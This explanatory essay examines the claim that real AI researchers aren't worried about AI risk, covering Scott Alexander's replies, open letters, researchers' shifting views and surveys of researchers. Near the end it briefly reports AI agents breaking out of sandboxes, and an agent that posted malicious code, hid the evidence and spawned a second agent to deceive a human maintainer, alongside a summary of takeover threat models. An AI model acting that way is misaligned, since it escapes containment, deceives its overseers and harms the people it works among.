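# The objection that "real AI researchers aren't worried" about AI risk, and Scott Alexander's reply

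## The objection and Scott Alexander's two replies

"Real AI researchers aren't worried" is a common answer to warnings that artificial intelligence (AI) could bring disaster on all of humanity. People who give this answer grant that physicists, philosophers and billionaires have voiced the fear, but say that the people who build AI do not share it. The answer spread in early 2015, after the physicist Stephen Hawking and the businessmen Elon Musk and Bill Gates had each spoken publicly of the danger. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, replied to it twice. He replied at length in a May 2015 post on the blog, *AI Researchers On AI Risk* (the 2015 post), and briefly in his *Superintelligence FAQ* (the FAQ), which he published on the forum LessWrong in September 2016.

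The danger comes from superintelligence, meaning an AI much more intelligent than any human. Writers on the subject call it an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a similarly permanent and severe loss of human control over the future. The worry rests on the alignment problem, the problem of making an advanced AI pursue what people want and not merely what they literally specified. An AI could therefore be dangerous without hating people. Alexander's example in the FAQ is an AI whose only goal is to cure cancer. Killing everyone with nuclear missiles would quickly and reliably bring cancer down to zero, and the literal order doesn't rule this out. A superintelligence would understand that its makers had meant something else, but it would still be following the order they gave.

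### The objection as it stood in 2015

The journalist Erik Sofge made the fullest version of the objection in Popular Science's *Bill Gates Fears A.I., But A.I. Researchers Know Better* (2015). He questioned people who worked on machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from data. They included Yann LeCun, who directed AI research at Facebook, Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, and the two founders of the start-up Vicarious. Sofge concluded that "genuine A.I. researchers" did not fear superintelligence sneaking up on them. He asked why anyone should let Gates persuade them otherwise if the people closest to the research gave the subject low priority. A shorter piece in the magazine's March issue, *Why Artificial Intelligence Will Not Obliterate Humanity*, made the more careful claim that, of those who work in AI, "few are particularly worried about runaway superintelligence".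 In it, Bengio said that people in his field worried instead about the fear-mongering.

The news site Fusion centered its version of the objection on Andrew Ng, who had taught AI at Stanford, built it at Google, and was by then chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu. In the interview, which is still available as Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, Ng said he saw no path by which the software he and his colleagues wrote could "turn evil", and compared working on that danger to working on overpopulation on Mars. The same article has a paragraph on an AI builder who was less relaxed than Ng. Demis Hassabis, a founder of the AI company DeepMind, had made an ethics board a condition of selling the company to Google.

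In May 2015, Marginal Revolution published *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* by Ramez Naam, formerly of Microsoft. Naam pointed out that Musk, Hawking and Gates were not AI researchers and quoted four people who were: LeCun, Ng, Oren Etzioni of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and Michael Littman of Brown University. Littman worried about trading algorithms crashing the economy or power grids overreacting to fluctuations, but thought it unrealistic that computers would suddenly wake up and turn on their makers. Naam added that he was not an AI researcher himself.

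The objection combines a factual premise, that AI researchers are not worried about AI risk, with an inference from it, that nobody else needs to be.

Testing the premise requires asking researchers, and the evidence needed depends on how strongly the premise is stated. One counterexample refutes "no real researcher is worried", but "few are worried" could still be true if a dozen were, so only a count could settle it. The inference holds only if building today's systems gives a person good judgement about much more powerful ones. A list of worried researchers doesn't refute that inference. If anything, anyone who offers such a list relies on it, since they also ask readers to go by what researchers think.

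### The 2015 post

Alexander begins by complaining that skeptics keep changing whose concern would count. By his account, people told him around 2007 to come back when somebody other than internet crackpots believed in AI risk. After Gates, Hawking and Musk said they were concerned, people asked for real experts in the field instead. He accuses the three articles of quoting only the same few skeptics, and he responds with a list of researchers who are worried.

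Under his criteria, a person had to be either a full professor at a good school with many highly cited papers or a well-respected scientist at a big company, and had to work in AI or machine learning. They also had to have made several strong statements about "a near-term singularity and/or extreme risk from superintelligent AI". The singularity is the point at which machines outthink people and start to design better machines.

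Ten living researchers made the list, and Alexander added Alan Turing and Turing's wartime colleague I. J. Good, both of whom had written decades earlier about machines surpassing humans. The best known of the ten was Stuart Russell of Berkeley, co-author of the standard AI textbook. Russell expected safety to become as central to AI as containing the reaction is to nuclear fusion research, and he said that senior colleagues who had never publicly shown concern were privately starting to take the issue seriously. David McAllester, of the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago, called machines that design smarter versions of themselves an "incredibly dangerous scenario", though he thought the early stages of general AI would be safe and a good time for experiments. Richard Sutton, co-author of the most widely used textbook on reinforcement learning (training a program by reward), saw a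 significant chance of human-level AI within his listeners' lifetimes and said that such AIs "will not be under our control".

The others were Shane Legg, Marcus Hutter, Jürgen Schmidhuber, Hans Moravec, Steve Omohundro, Murray Shanahan and Andrew Davison. Legg had founded DeepMind with Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, and Alexander notes that all three had signed the Future of Life Institute's open letter on AI.

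Alexander words the objection as "never real experts", and his list refutes that, since nobody could call Russell or Sutton an outsider. But the list is weaker than it looks. The "and/or" in its criteria lets in some people who had gone on record only as expecting superintelligence, not as fearing it. Moravec expected robots to supplant humanity and welcomed the prospect. Davison took the singularity very seriously but mostly declined to say whether it would be good or bad, beyond placing himself outside the "super-optimistic camp". Hutter, in the passage Alexander chose, is mainly speculating about how a society of virtual agents would evolve. For Moravec and Shanahan, the main evidence is a book description on Amazon. The list also doesn't show how common worry is among AI researchers, since ten eminent names could come from a field in which half the researchers are worried or from one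 in which hardly anybody is.

Alexander seems to have anticipated some of this, because he did not want the matter to come down to "dueling lists of luminaries". He spends the rest of the 2015 post arguing that the two camps hardly disagree. Skeptics, he writes, keep saying that nobody is anywhere near human-level AI or has an obvious path to it, and that banning AI research would be idiotic. He accepts both points and says the leaders of the AI risk movement do too. He describes both camps, in nearly the same words, as wanting a few bright people to start on the preliminaries without panic or bans.

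Alexander's main example is LeCun, who had described the singularity as so far off that one can write science fiction about it. But LeCun also said that even a very unlikely and very distant AI uprising called for thought, precautions and guidelines, and he compared these to the bioethics panels that came before the wide use of genetic engineering. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research, who also appeared regularly in the reassuring articles, told NPR that the stakes justified time and effort even if the chance of such scenarios was small.

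The Week's *Bill Gates* also quotes Horvitz telling an interviewer that he "fundamentally" did not think people would lose control of AI. The agreement Alexander found is therefore about what to do now, and wide disagreement remains about how likely disaster is. This agreement does not refute the objection's factual premise, because LeCun and Horvitz were not worried in the ordinary sense of the word. It is a better reply to the inference that preparing is pointless. Both men are often cited for the objection, yet they thought disaster unlikely and still wanted people to prepare for it, so nobody can cite them in support of that inference.

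Within days, Krakovna (2015) summarized the post for the Future of Life Institute in *What AI Researchers Say About Risks from AI*, writing that researchers agree that hype is bad and that research into the risks is good. Her summary omits a concession near the end of the post. Alexander admits to "very serious differences of opinion" about how quickly to act, and he traces them to the idea of a fast takeoff, in which AI passes from roughly human ability to far beyond it too quickly for anyone to prepare along the way. He saw less evidence than he would have liked that most AI researchers with opinions on the subject understood this possibility or knew the technical work on it. One of his examples is Etzioni's remark, in Naam's article, that it is a mistake to assume a smart computer will create its own goals, whereas the danger that worried people describe comes from a machine that sticks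 to the goal its makers gave it.

This admission is awkward for a post that cites researchers' views as evidence. If most of them do not know the argument, their views count for less, whether or not they are worried.

### The survey behind both replies

Alexander cites the same survey in both texts as evidence of when advanced AI might arrive. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom 2016) reports the results of a questionnaire that the two philosophers sent to about 550 people in 2012 and 2013. They asked when "high-level machine intelligence" would exist, meaning a machine able to match or beat an ordinary person in most professions. They also asked how soon superintelligence would follow and how good or bad the result would be for humanity. The questionnaire went to four groups: people who had attended a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, people at two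 conferences on artificial general intelligence (AGI), members of the Greek AI association, and the hundred most-cited authors in the field.

| Group | Replies | Median year for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence | Median probability of superintelligence within 30 years after that | Mean probability of existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2048 | 60% | 18% |
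| AGI conferences | 72 of 111 | 2040 | 90% | 24% |
| Greek AI association | 26 of 250 | 2050 | 55% | 6% |
| Most-cited authors | 29 of 100 | 2050 | 50% | 8% |
| All | 170 of 549 | 2040 | 75% | 18% |

In the 2015 post Alexander writes that 75% of the researchers believe superintelligence will follow within thirty years. The 75% is the median probability that respondents gave, and among the most-cited authors it was 50%. In the FAQ he has "leading AI scientists" expecting human-level AI as early as 2040, with more-than-human AI "shortly after". But 2040 is the figure for the whole sample, and 72 of the 170 replies came from the AGI conferences, whose participants were committed to building general AI. The most-cited authors, who best fit the word "leading", said 2050. The whole sample put the chance of superintelligence within two years of human-level AI at only 10%, and the most-cited authors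 put it at 5%. Alexander later wrote on Slate Star Codex that the survey had oversampled "experts at weird futurist conferences".

People who find the topic silly may also have ignored the questionnaire. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a famous critic of AI, refused to answer it and called it biased. Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 people who had not replied and got three more answers. These gave no sign that those who hadn't replied expected later dates, but three answers are too few to show much.

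Only the last column of the table bears on the factual premise, and Alexander doesn't use it in either text. A mean of 8% for existential catastrophe among the most-cited authors is hard to reconcile with "not worried", even if it comes from 29 people and a few high answers may have raised it. Müller and Bostrom also mention a much older poll of sixty-seven British and American computer scientists working in or close to AI, which the AI researcher Donald Michie reported in 1973. Of those who answered a question about machines ultimately taking over human affairs, about half called the risk negligible and most of the rest called it substantial.

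### The FAQ's shorter answer

The FAQ introduces the case for worry, loosely adapted from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), and covers the objection only briefly. Question 1.1 is whether anyone in the real world thinks about this. Alexander says yes and names Legg, Hawking, Gates, Musk, Russell and Bostrom. Only Legg and Russell are AI researchers. The others are an astrophysicist, two businessmen and a philosopher, and according to the objection, readers should discount the views of such people.

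The 2015 post lists professors concerned about AI risk and mentions the Future of Life Institute's 2015 open letter. The LessWrong text of the FAQ does neither, though readers often confuse the two texts. A commenter on the FAQ asked for a seventh question on why very smart people in high places say there is no problem.

In 2016, Alexander also tested a draft of the FAQ alongside three other essays on AI risk and an unrelated control essay. Slate Star Codex's *AI Persuasion Experiment Results* reports that, among about three thousand readers, concern rose by an average of half a point on a ten-point scale, and about two-thirds of the effect remained a month later.

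Alexander quotes Ng's Mars comparison in question 2, which asks whether it is too early to worry about machines that are not yet as smart as rats. He places Ng at Facebook, though Ng worked for Baidu. Ng had used the comparison repeatedly. Higginbotham (2016) heard it at a conference that March and reported it in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*. In the Fusion interview, Ng had said that overpopulation on Mars may be a pressing problem in hundreds of years, but that he did not know how to work on it productively now, and that he felt the same about evil AI.

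Alexander first replies "maybe," then argues that whether it is too early depends on how much warning people will get. He imagines an intelligence scale on which computers start level with rats in 2020 and gain two points a year. If average humans are at 100 and Einstein is at 200, computers match the average human in 2070 and Einstein in 2120, which leaves fifty years to adjust. But evolution took far longer to get from rats to chimps than from chimps to people, so perhaps humans all fall within a narrow range near the top of the scale. If the average human is at 98 and Einstein is at 100, people have only one year to adjust.

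Alexander then takes the Mars comparison literally. He imagines 100 colonists who double their number every twenty years on a planet with room for 10 billion, and who don't worry until it is 75% full. After *t* years the population is 100 × 2^(*t*/20), which reaches 7.5 billion after about 523 years and 10 billion a little over eight years later. Alexander gives 458 and 464 years, which would roughly fit a planet with room for one billion. The correction doesn't affect his point, because the time between starting to worry and running out of room is 20 × log₂(4/3) years, or about 8.3, however large the planet is.

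The calculation counts against Ng only if AI improves exponentially, the way a colony's population grows. Ng told Fusion that human-level AI would need "significantly different algorithms and ideas", and new ideas don't come at a rate that keeps doubling, though they can come sooner than expected. Alexander gives the example of the board game Go. As late as September 2015, no program had beaten a professional in a fair game, but in March 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol four games to one. Ng also complained that there was nothing useful to work on. The FAQ replies in question 6 with a list of open research problems, including how an AI that rewrites its own code could prove that its goals will stay the same.

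All of that answers the "too early" argument. A reader who consulted the FAQ to learn which AI researchers are worried would find the two names in question 1.1.

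## Named researchers and signed statements

A list like Alexander's refutes only the strong form of the objection, that no real AI researchers are worried, and a skeptic can always draw up a rival list. Alexander called his own list "kind of a counter-list" to Naam's on Slate Star Codex.

A signed statement is better evidence than a blogger's list in one respect, because the signatories have accepted a particular text and nobody has to guess their opinion from a book description. How much a signature proves depends on that text, and the four best-known statements since 2015 contain very different requests.

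### The 2015 open letter

In January 2015, four months before Alexander's post, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter on AI. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) recommends only more research on making AI "robust and beneficial", and adds that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". The letter does not contain the words "extinction" or "superintelligence", and its most negative word is "pitfalls". More than 70 AI scientists and safety researchers had signed by 11 January, according to *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) from CSER, a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk. The institute now counts 11,251 signatures.

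Many of the people journalists were quoting as unworried signed the letter. Its prominent signatories include LeCun, Etzioni, Horvitz and Bengio, as well as both founders of Vicarious, a company that was doing nothing about superintelligence when Sofge asked about it for Popular Science. Etzioni later wrote "No, Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity" (2016). Allan Dafoe and Russell, who had also signed the letter, replied in MIT Technology Review with "Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence". They complained that Etzioni had attacked Bostrom's use of surveys but ignored the explanation of the danger that had made Bostrom's book influential.

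The letter therefore supports Alexander's view that the two camps agreed in 2015 about what to do. It is almost useless as evidence that anybody was worried, because so many people who weren't worried signed it.

### The pause letter and the people who signed it

The Future of Life Institute published the letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* on 22 March 2023, just after OpenAI had released GPT-4, then its strongest model. The signatories called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, which would have cost AI companies money. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include "all key actors". If the labs could not agree on it quickly, governments were to impose a moratorium. Other AI research could continue, and the labs would use the six months to write shared safety rules with outside experts.

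Bengio, Russell, Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak were among the first to sign, according to The Decoder's *Musk, Wozniak, Bengio*. The institute counts 31,810 signatories. Each formally endorsed a specific halt because of dangers that included "loss of control of our civilization".

For *Why They're Worried*, a course paper, MIT students Struckman and Kupiec (2023) asked some of the signatories what they had meant by signing. The students emailed the first hundred signatories with public addresses and nearly every early signatory connected with MIT, 143 people in all. They received 37 contributions and interviewed 21 people, and they concede that the sample was very small and biased.

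A large majority did not expect the apocalypse that parts of the letter describe, though Struckman and Kupiec give no exact number. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line" and said that "Doomsday is not upon us". Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought the letter made the wrong request for the wrong reasons. One signatory had not read all of it. Almost nobody expected a pause. They signed because they thought companies were releasing poorly understood systems too fast, and because they wanted regulators and the public to notice. They usually worried most about disinformation, lost jobs, military use or the power of a few companies.

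A few did have extinction in mind. James Koppel, a software researcher, argued that even a 1% chance of AI wiping out humanity was enough reason not to build it. Andrew Barto, who wrote the reinforcement learning textbook with Sutton, raised the alignment problem.

The 37 volunteers are not a basis for estimating what share of the pause letter's 31,810 signatories fear extinction, but they do show that a signature is poor evidence of that fear. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, for example, signed the letter and still thinks the fear is overblown. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a former OpenAI and Anthropic employee, said on television that humanity might not survive the next five years. Marcus (2026) replied in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* that AI has many real risks and that "absurd end-of-the-world fantasies" have made things worse.

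### The CAIS statement

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, left far less room for signatures of that kind when it published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* in May 2023. The statement begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and ranks that risk with pandemics and nuclear war. In a short preface, the center explains that people find it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that it wanted them to know how many others took those risks seriously.

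Anyone who signs this agrees that AI might cause human extinction and that reducing the risk is worth a large effort. Signers don't give a probability or a date, or endorse any policy, so someone who put the chance at one in a thousand could honestly sign.

Hinton and Bengio head the list, followed by the chief executives of the three leading Western labs: Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Other researchers who signed include Russell, Legg, Barto, David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Ilya Sutskever, who was OpenAI's chief scientist at the time. None of these people are outsiders, so the statement refutes the strong form of the objection more thoroughly than Alexander's list did. Horvitz also signed, but he had said years earlier that a small chance of catastrophe justified time and effort, so his signature doesn't show that he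 changed his mind.

Critics of the pause letter had already complained that talk of extinction draws attention away from harm that AI is doing now. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, made this complaint in the title of a reply that Struckman and Kupiec cite, *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*. "Ignores" was too strong, because the letter's questions about propaganda and lost jobs come before its question about nonhuman minds. Its references also include *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), a critique of large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues that is a standard work in AI ethics. The complaint fits the CAIS statement better, since that statement's one sentence mentions no present harm.

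Russell had answered this kind of complaint in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). According to Alexander's *Book Review* on Slate Star Codex, Russell thinks many of today's problems with AI arise because systems pursue an easily described quantity instead of what people really want, and he expects superintelligent systems to have the same fault. If he is right, research on the present problem is also research on the future one. But that doesn't settle how to divide public attention between the two, which is much of what the critics care about.

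### The call for a prohibition

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute released its *Statement on Superintelligence*. The signatories call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" to last until there is both strong public support and a broad scientific consensus that people can build it safely and controllably.

More than 1,500 people had signed the call when BetaKit published *Canadian AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton join global call*, and 134,015 had signed by September 2026. Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed, as did researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, according to the Future of Life Institute. Other signatories include the political strategist Steve Bannon, the former national security adviser Susan Rice and the singer Kate Bush. The total therefore measures public support and cannot be used to count worried researchers.

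Signatories disagree about what they signed. Russell, quoted in The Daily Beast's *Godfathers of AI Warn Superintelligence Could Trigger Human Extinction*, wrote that the statement was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a proposal to require adequate safety measures. Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, called it "a short, unequivocal call for a global ban". The wording favors the second reading because it requires public support, which is not a safety measure, and a scientific consensus that superintelligence is safe, which can hardly exist while researchers as prominent as Hinton and Bengio think it is not.

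### Who has changed their mind since 2015

Bengio has changed his position the most. In 2012 he said that a mouse's brain was infinitely more intelligent than any algorithm, but added "ask me again in 10 years", according to University Affairs' *'We haven't yet had an AI Hiroshima'* (2024). In 2015 he was one of Sofge's unworried experts, and LeCun cited him for the view that "we have quite a bit of time". In *Will Machines Eliminate Us?*, Knight (2016) asked him about AI that improves itself and becomes difficult to control. Bengio replied that machines improve "very, very slowly, and in very specialized ways", and that he worried more about people misusing AI than about computers taking over.

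Bengio's reasons for calm in that interview were mostly facts about the technology at the time. For example, he said that no machine could yet read a paragraph and answer any question about it the way a person would. Language models can now more or less do that. Bengio later signed the pause letter, the CAIS statement and the call for a prohibition, and in 2025 he founded LawZero, a nonprofit.

Hinton had been optimistic, though he had no such record of public reassurance. In November 2026, at the Hinton Lectures, which he hosts in Toronto, he said that he and his peers had assumed throughout his career that neural networks becoming smarter than people would be a good thing. He now thinks that superintelligence is closer than he ever believed and that nobody knows how to keep it under control. "Being intelligent and wanting what we want" are two very different things, he said (Field, 2026,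 *'Sock puppets'*).

Bengio and Hinton are better evidence against the objection than anyone on Alexander's list, which included neither of them. A commenter under the 2015 post compared worried AI researchers to astrophysicists who believe in life on Mars, reasoning that people who expect such things are more likely to enter the field. That may explain some of the names Alexander chose, but it can't explain Bengio, who spent decades in the field before he became alarmed, or Hinton, who entered it expecting smarter machines to be good for people.

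Paul Christiano, the speaker Hinton introduced in Toronto, was already worried about AI risk when he signed the 2015 letter as a graduate student at Berkeley. He later led alignment research at OpenAI, where he developed reinforcement learning from human feedback, the technique of training a model on people's ratings of its answers. He recently joined OpenAI's board. He told the Toronto audience that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes him explaining that, in a takeover, AI systems pursuing their own goals would "call the shots", and people who tried to stop them would be as helpless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die. He put the risk of a takeover in the coming year alone at about 10% (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk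 next year at about 10%*).

Russell's position has hardly changed, except in which policy statements he is willing to sign. In *Human Compatible* he says he has yet to see a reasonable objection to the view that badly designed superintelligent machines would be a serious danger. He also answers Ng's comparison of worrying about AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. If astronomers found a large asteroid due to hit Earth in 2069, he writes, nobody would wait until 2068 to start work, because the time needed to find a solution couldn't be known in advance.

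Schmidhuber and Sutton are weaker examples for Alexander's purpose, judging by the statements he quotes. Schmidhuber called Russell's concerns reasonable, then discussed Gödel machines, hypothetical programs that change their own code only after proving that the change serves their original goal. He wrote that the first builder could give such a machine a good goal, but other people would build machines with other goals, and all would compete for a niche. He presents this as a forecast and proposes nothing to prevent it. Sutton wanted legal and political mechanisms "to ensure that this works out well", but he also said that "inevitably, conventional humans will be less important", and he warned against making "superintelligent slaves" because they would become adversaries. Both men expected people to lose control of AI, which is the premise of the worry, but neither sounds like he was trying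 to prevent it.

LeCun, by contrast, has become firmer in his lack of concern. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Hinton and Bengio, and Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, calls him the only one of the three who is not deeply concerned. He told Forlini that he was not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, in July 2026, LeCun said the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and blamed the "leaky and horribly designed" sandboxes (closed test environments) that should have contained them.

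Christiano drew the opposite lesson from a similar case. In a test by the UK AI Security Institute, an agent built on Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code on the software site GitHub to complete its task. When a human maintainer got in the way, the agent hid the evidence and created a second agent, which posed as an ordinary user and argued that the request was reasonable.

Christiano could accept LeCun's sentence about the agents word for word, because the alignment problem is that a machine can do exactly what it was asked by means nobody wanted. They disagree about whether ordinary engineering can fix this. LeCun thinks it can. Christiano told Patel (2026), in the interview *Paul Christiano*, that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence.

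Like LeCun, Michael I. Jordan, a machine learning pioneer and emeritus professor at Berkeley, is a skeptic, and in October 2026 he restated the objection almost in its 2015 form. Cerf (2026), in *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, asked him whether he saw real fear of extinction among young researchers. "Not among researchers," Jordan answered. He attributed the fear to young employees of AI companies, many of whom, he said, "aren't really engineers". He described Hinton as arguing that engineers will copy the brain in silicon, run many copies and pool what they learn, and said that none of these steps was credible. He was gentler about Bengio, who he said "takes action" on safety. But Hinton and Bengio are researchers by any ordinary standard, so Jordan's answer can be true only as a claim about how common the fear is among researchers.

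### Whether the two camps still agree

Alexander's claim that the camps hardly disagree was fair in 2015. Krakovna endorsed it for the Future of Life Institute, and Russell ended his chapter on the debate by quoting Alexander's description of two camps that both wanted some early research and no bans. Alexander also denied that the camps disagreed about when human-level AI would arrive. He pointed out that Bostrom and Luke Muehlhauser, who had run the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expected it later than the researchers in Müller and Bostrom's survey did.

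The agreement about bans weakened in 2023, when the pause letter called for a government moratorium if the labs would not stop by themselves. It ended in 2025, when the institute that had published Krakovna's summary called for a prohibition on superintelligence and Russell signed. Christiano wants labs to pause work on better algorithms, a large part of what AI researchers work on, until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. "I think they should stop that right now," he said. His position conflicts with Alexander's claim that nobody was demanding a ban on AI research, even if the 2025 prohibition does not because it covers only superintelligence.

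The camps now also disagree about timing. Christiano, speaking as a private citizen, told Patel he saw a one-in-three chance of a superintelligence able to overthrow a government within a year. Five weeks earlier, LeCun had told an audience in Seoul that AI taking over the world was science fiction and that today's systems were not smart enough to control humanity. He argued that AI advances gradually, in many fields at once, so no superhuman machine could suddenly appear and rule people. 박 (2026) reports in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* that LeCun also opposed slowing development, which the industry was debating after Amodei, Altman and others warned that AI might escape control. He still wanted safety standards, and said that with the right ones, developing AI would be safer than building jet aircraft.

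## What surveys of AI researchers found

Only a survey can test Jordan's answer. The results of two large surveys can both be right, though they seem to contradict each other, because researchers answered different questions. In the AI Impacts survey, researchers estimated the chance of human extinction or something comparable, and the median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording. In the University College London (UCL) survey, researchers were asked what worried them most, and about 3% named existential risk.

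### Etzioni's poll of 2016

Oren Etzioni tried to settle whether AI researchers were worried with a poll that asked only when they expected superintelligence. In March 2016, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, sent an anonymous questionnaire to 193 of its fellows on his behalf. The society elects fellows for significant contributions, usually over ten years or more, so they clearly count as real AI researchers. The only question, which AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* (2019) reproduces, gave Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked, "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?" Of the 80 fellows who replied, none chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years, and 25% chose "never".

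Etzioni treated anything more than 25 years away as "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and concluded that few experts saw AI as a threat to humanity. Dafoe and Russell replied in MIT Technology Review that he had not asked the fellows about any threat. Russell had taken part in the poll and chosen "more than 25 years", so Etzioni's reasoning counted one of the most prominent worried researchers as unworried. Dafoe and Russell wrote that, by the same logic, people should ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change.

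They also pointed out that Müller and Bostrom had asked about harm. More than half of the most-cited authors who answered that survey gave at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would turn out "on balance bad" or "extremely bad". That figure is less alarming than it sounds, because it combines bad outcomes with catastrophic ones and comes from only 29 people.

Dafoe and Russell were right that researchers can expect superintelligence to be far off and still worry about it. The poll still gives skeptics some support, because the 20 fellows who answered "never" had no reason to fear superintelligence. In a short response, Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous fellow who had likened Bostrom to Donald Trump, and maintained that scientists should judge claims about AI risk by data. But he told Inverse that malevolent AI was "a reasonable thing to think about" on a scale of fifty or a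 hundred years.

### The AI Impacts survey

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, asking them directly how likely a catastrophe is. The 2023 results are the latest it has published. In October 2025, it still described the 2024 results as "coming soon" in its own FAQ about the survey's methods.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2023 round. The survey team tried to contact everyone who had published in 2022 at five leading AI conferences or in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. They found 18,459 working email addresses, offered $50 or an equal gift to charity for taking part, and received answers from 2,778 people, or 15%.

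Nearly all of these people answered two questions about catastrophe. For the first, they were asked to assume that "high-level machine intelligence" would exist at some point, meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They then assigned probabilities, totaling 100%, to five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The second question had three wordings, and each person received one at random.

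| What respondents gave a probability for | Answers | Median | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| An extremely bad long-run outcome, such as human extinction, if high-level machine intelligence exists | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causing the same | 661 | 10% | 51% |
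| AI advances causing the same within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

Losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction, so the probability in the third row should be no higher than the one in the row above. Its median is twice as high, so the difference between 5% and 10% is not reliable. In all four rows, at least half the respondents gave 5% or more, and over a third gave at least 10%.

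Grace and colleagues also asked some respondents about the alignment problem, quoting Russell's description that with advanced AI "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you ...". Of those who answered, 41% called this a very important problem and another 13% called it one of the most important in the field. A majority also thought it was harder than other problems in AI. When asked about AI safety research in general, 70% wanted society to give it more priority, up from 49% in 2016. The 70% figure is weaker evidence of worry about extinction, because the survey counted any work on reducing AI's risks as safety research, so someone who cared only about biased hiring software could have given the same answer.

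Respondents also considered an argument for something close to Alexander's fast takeoff: once AI does nearly all research, technological progress could become more than ten times faster within five years. The median respondent gave this about an even chance of being broadly correct. But the median estimate of the chance that AI would become vastly better than people at every profession within two years of matching them was only 10%, the same figure that Müller and Bostrom had found a decade earlier.

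Some results in the same paper support the skeptics. Most respondents (68%) thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, although nearly half of these optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad one. Most did not consider work on Russell's problem more valuable today than work on other problems, which is roughly Ng's position. Taking actions to gain power, which is central to a well-known argument for extinction risk, was the only one of eleven traits that AI systems might have by 2043 that the median respondent thought less likely than not. The share of respondents giving at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome fell from 48% in 2022 to 38% in 2023, during the year in which ChatGPT and two famous open letters brought the subject to the public.

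More than half of respondents also thought that concerns about future risks from AI come largely from misunderstandings of AI research, which is the usual complaint about outsiders from people who raise the objection. When Grace and colleagues asked how far this was the case, 44% answered "to a large extent" and 11% "almost entirely". Grace and colleagues didn't specify whose concerns or which risks they meant, so a respondent could have been thinking of robot uprisings in films or of Bostrom's book.

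Other surveys that Grace and colleagues review give somewhat lower figures. In a 2019 survey of 524 machine learning researchers, the median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 2%. In a 2022 survey at computational linguistics conferences, 36% of 327 respondents agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war, and 64% disagreed.

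### The UCL survey

In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) examined whether the public debate represents researchers' opinions. They distrusted surveys that ask for predictions, so they included an open-ended question: "What one thing most worries you about AI?"

They drew their sample from people who had posted AI papers on a popular preprint site between January 2020 and February 2024. This group is wider than the one AI Impacts contacted and includes scientists who apply AI in other fields and social scientists who study it, though three-quarters of respondents said their jobs mostly involved AI. In the summer of 2024 the team emailed 99,516 authors and offered no payment. They report a response rate of 7.6%, which counts the 7,595 surveys that people started. People completed 5,318, and the team analysed 4,260, or 4.3% of the number invited.

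Respondents wrote 3,718 answers in the box. The team sorted them by hand into 51 categories, placing each answer in up to three.

| Greatest worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Jobs | 7.1% |
| Public misunderstanding of AI | 5.4% |
| Hype | 5.1% |
| Bias | 4.5% |
| Privacy | 4.0% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
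| Nothing | 1.4% |

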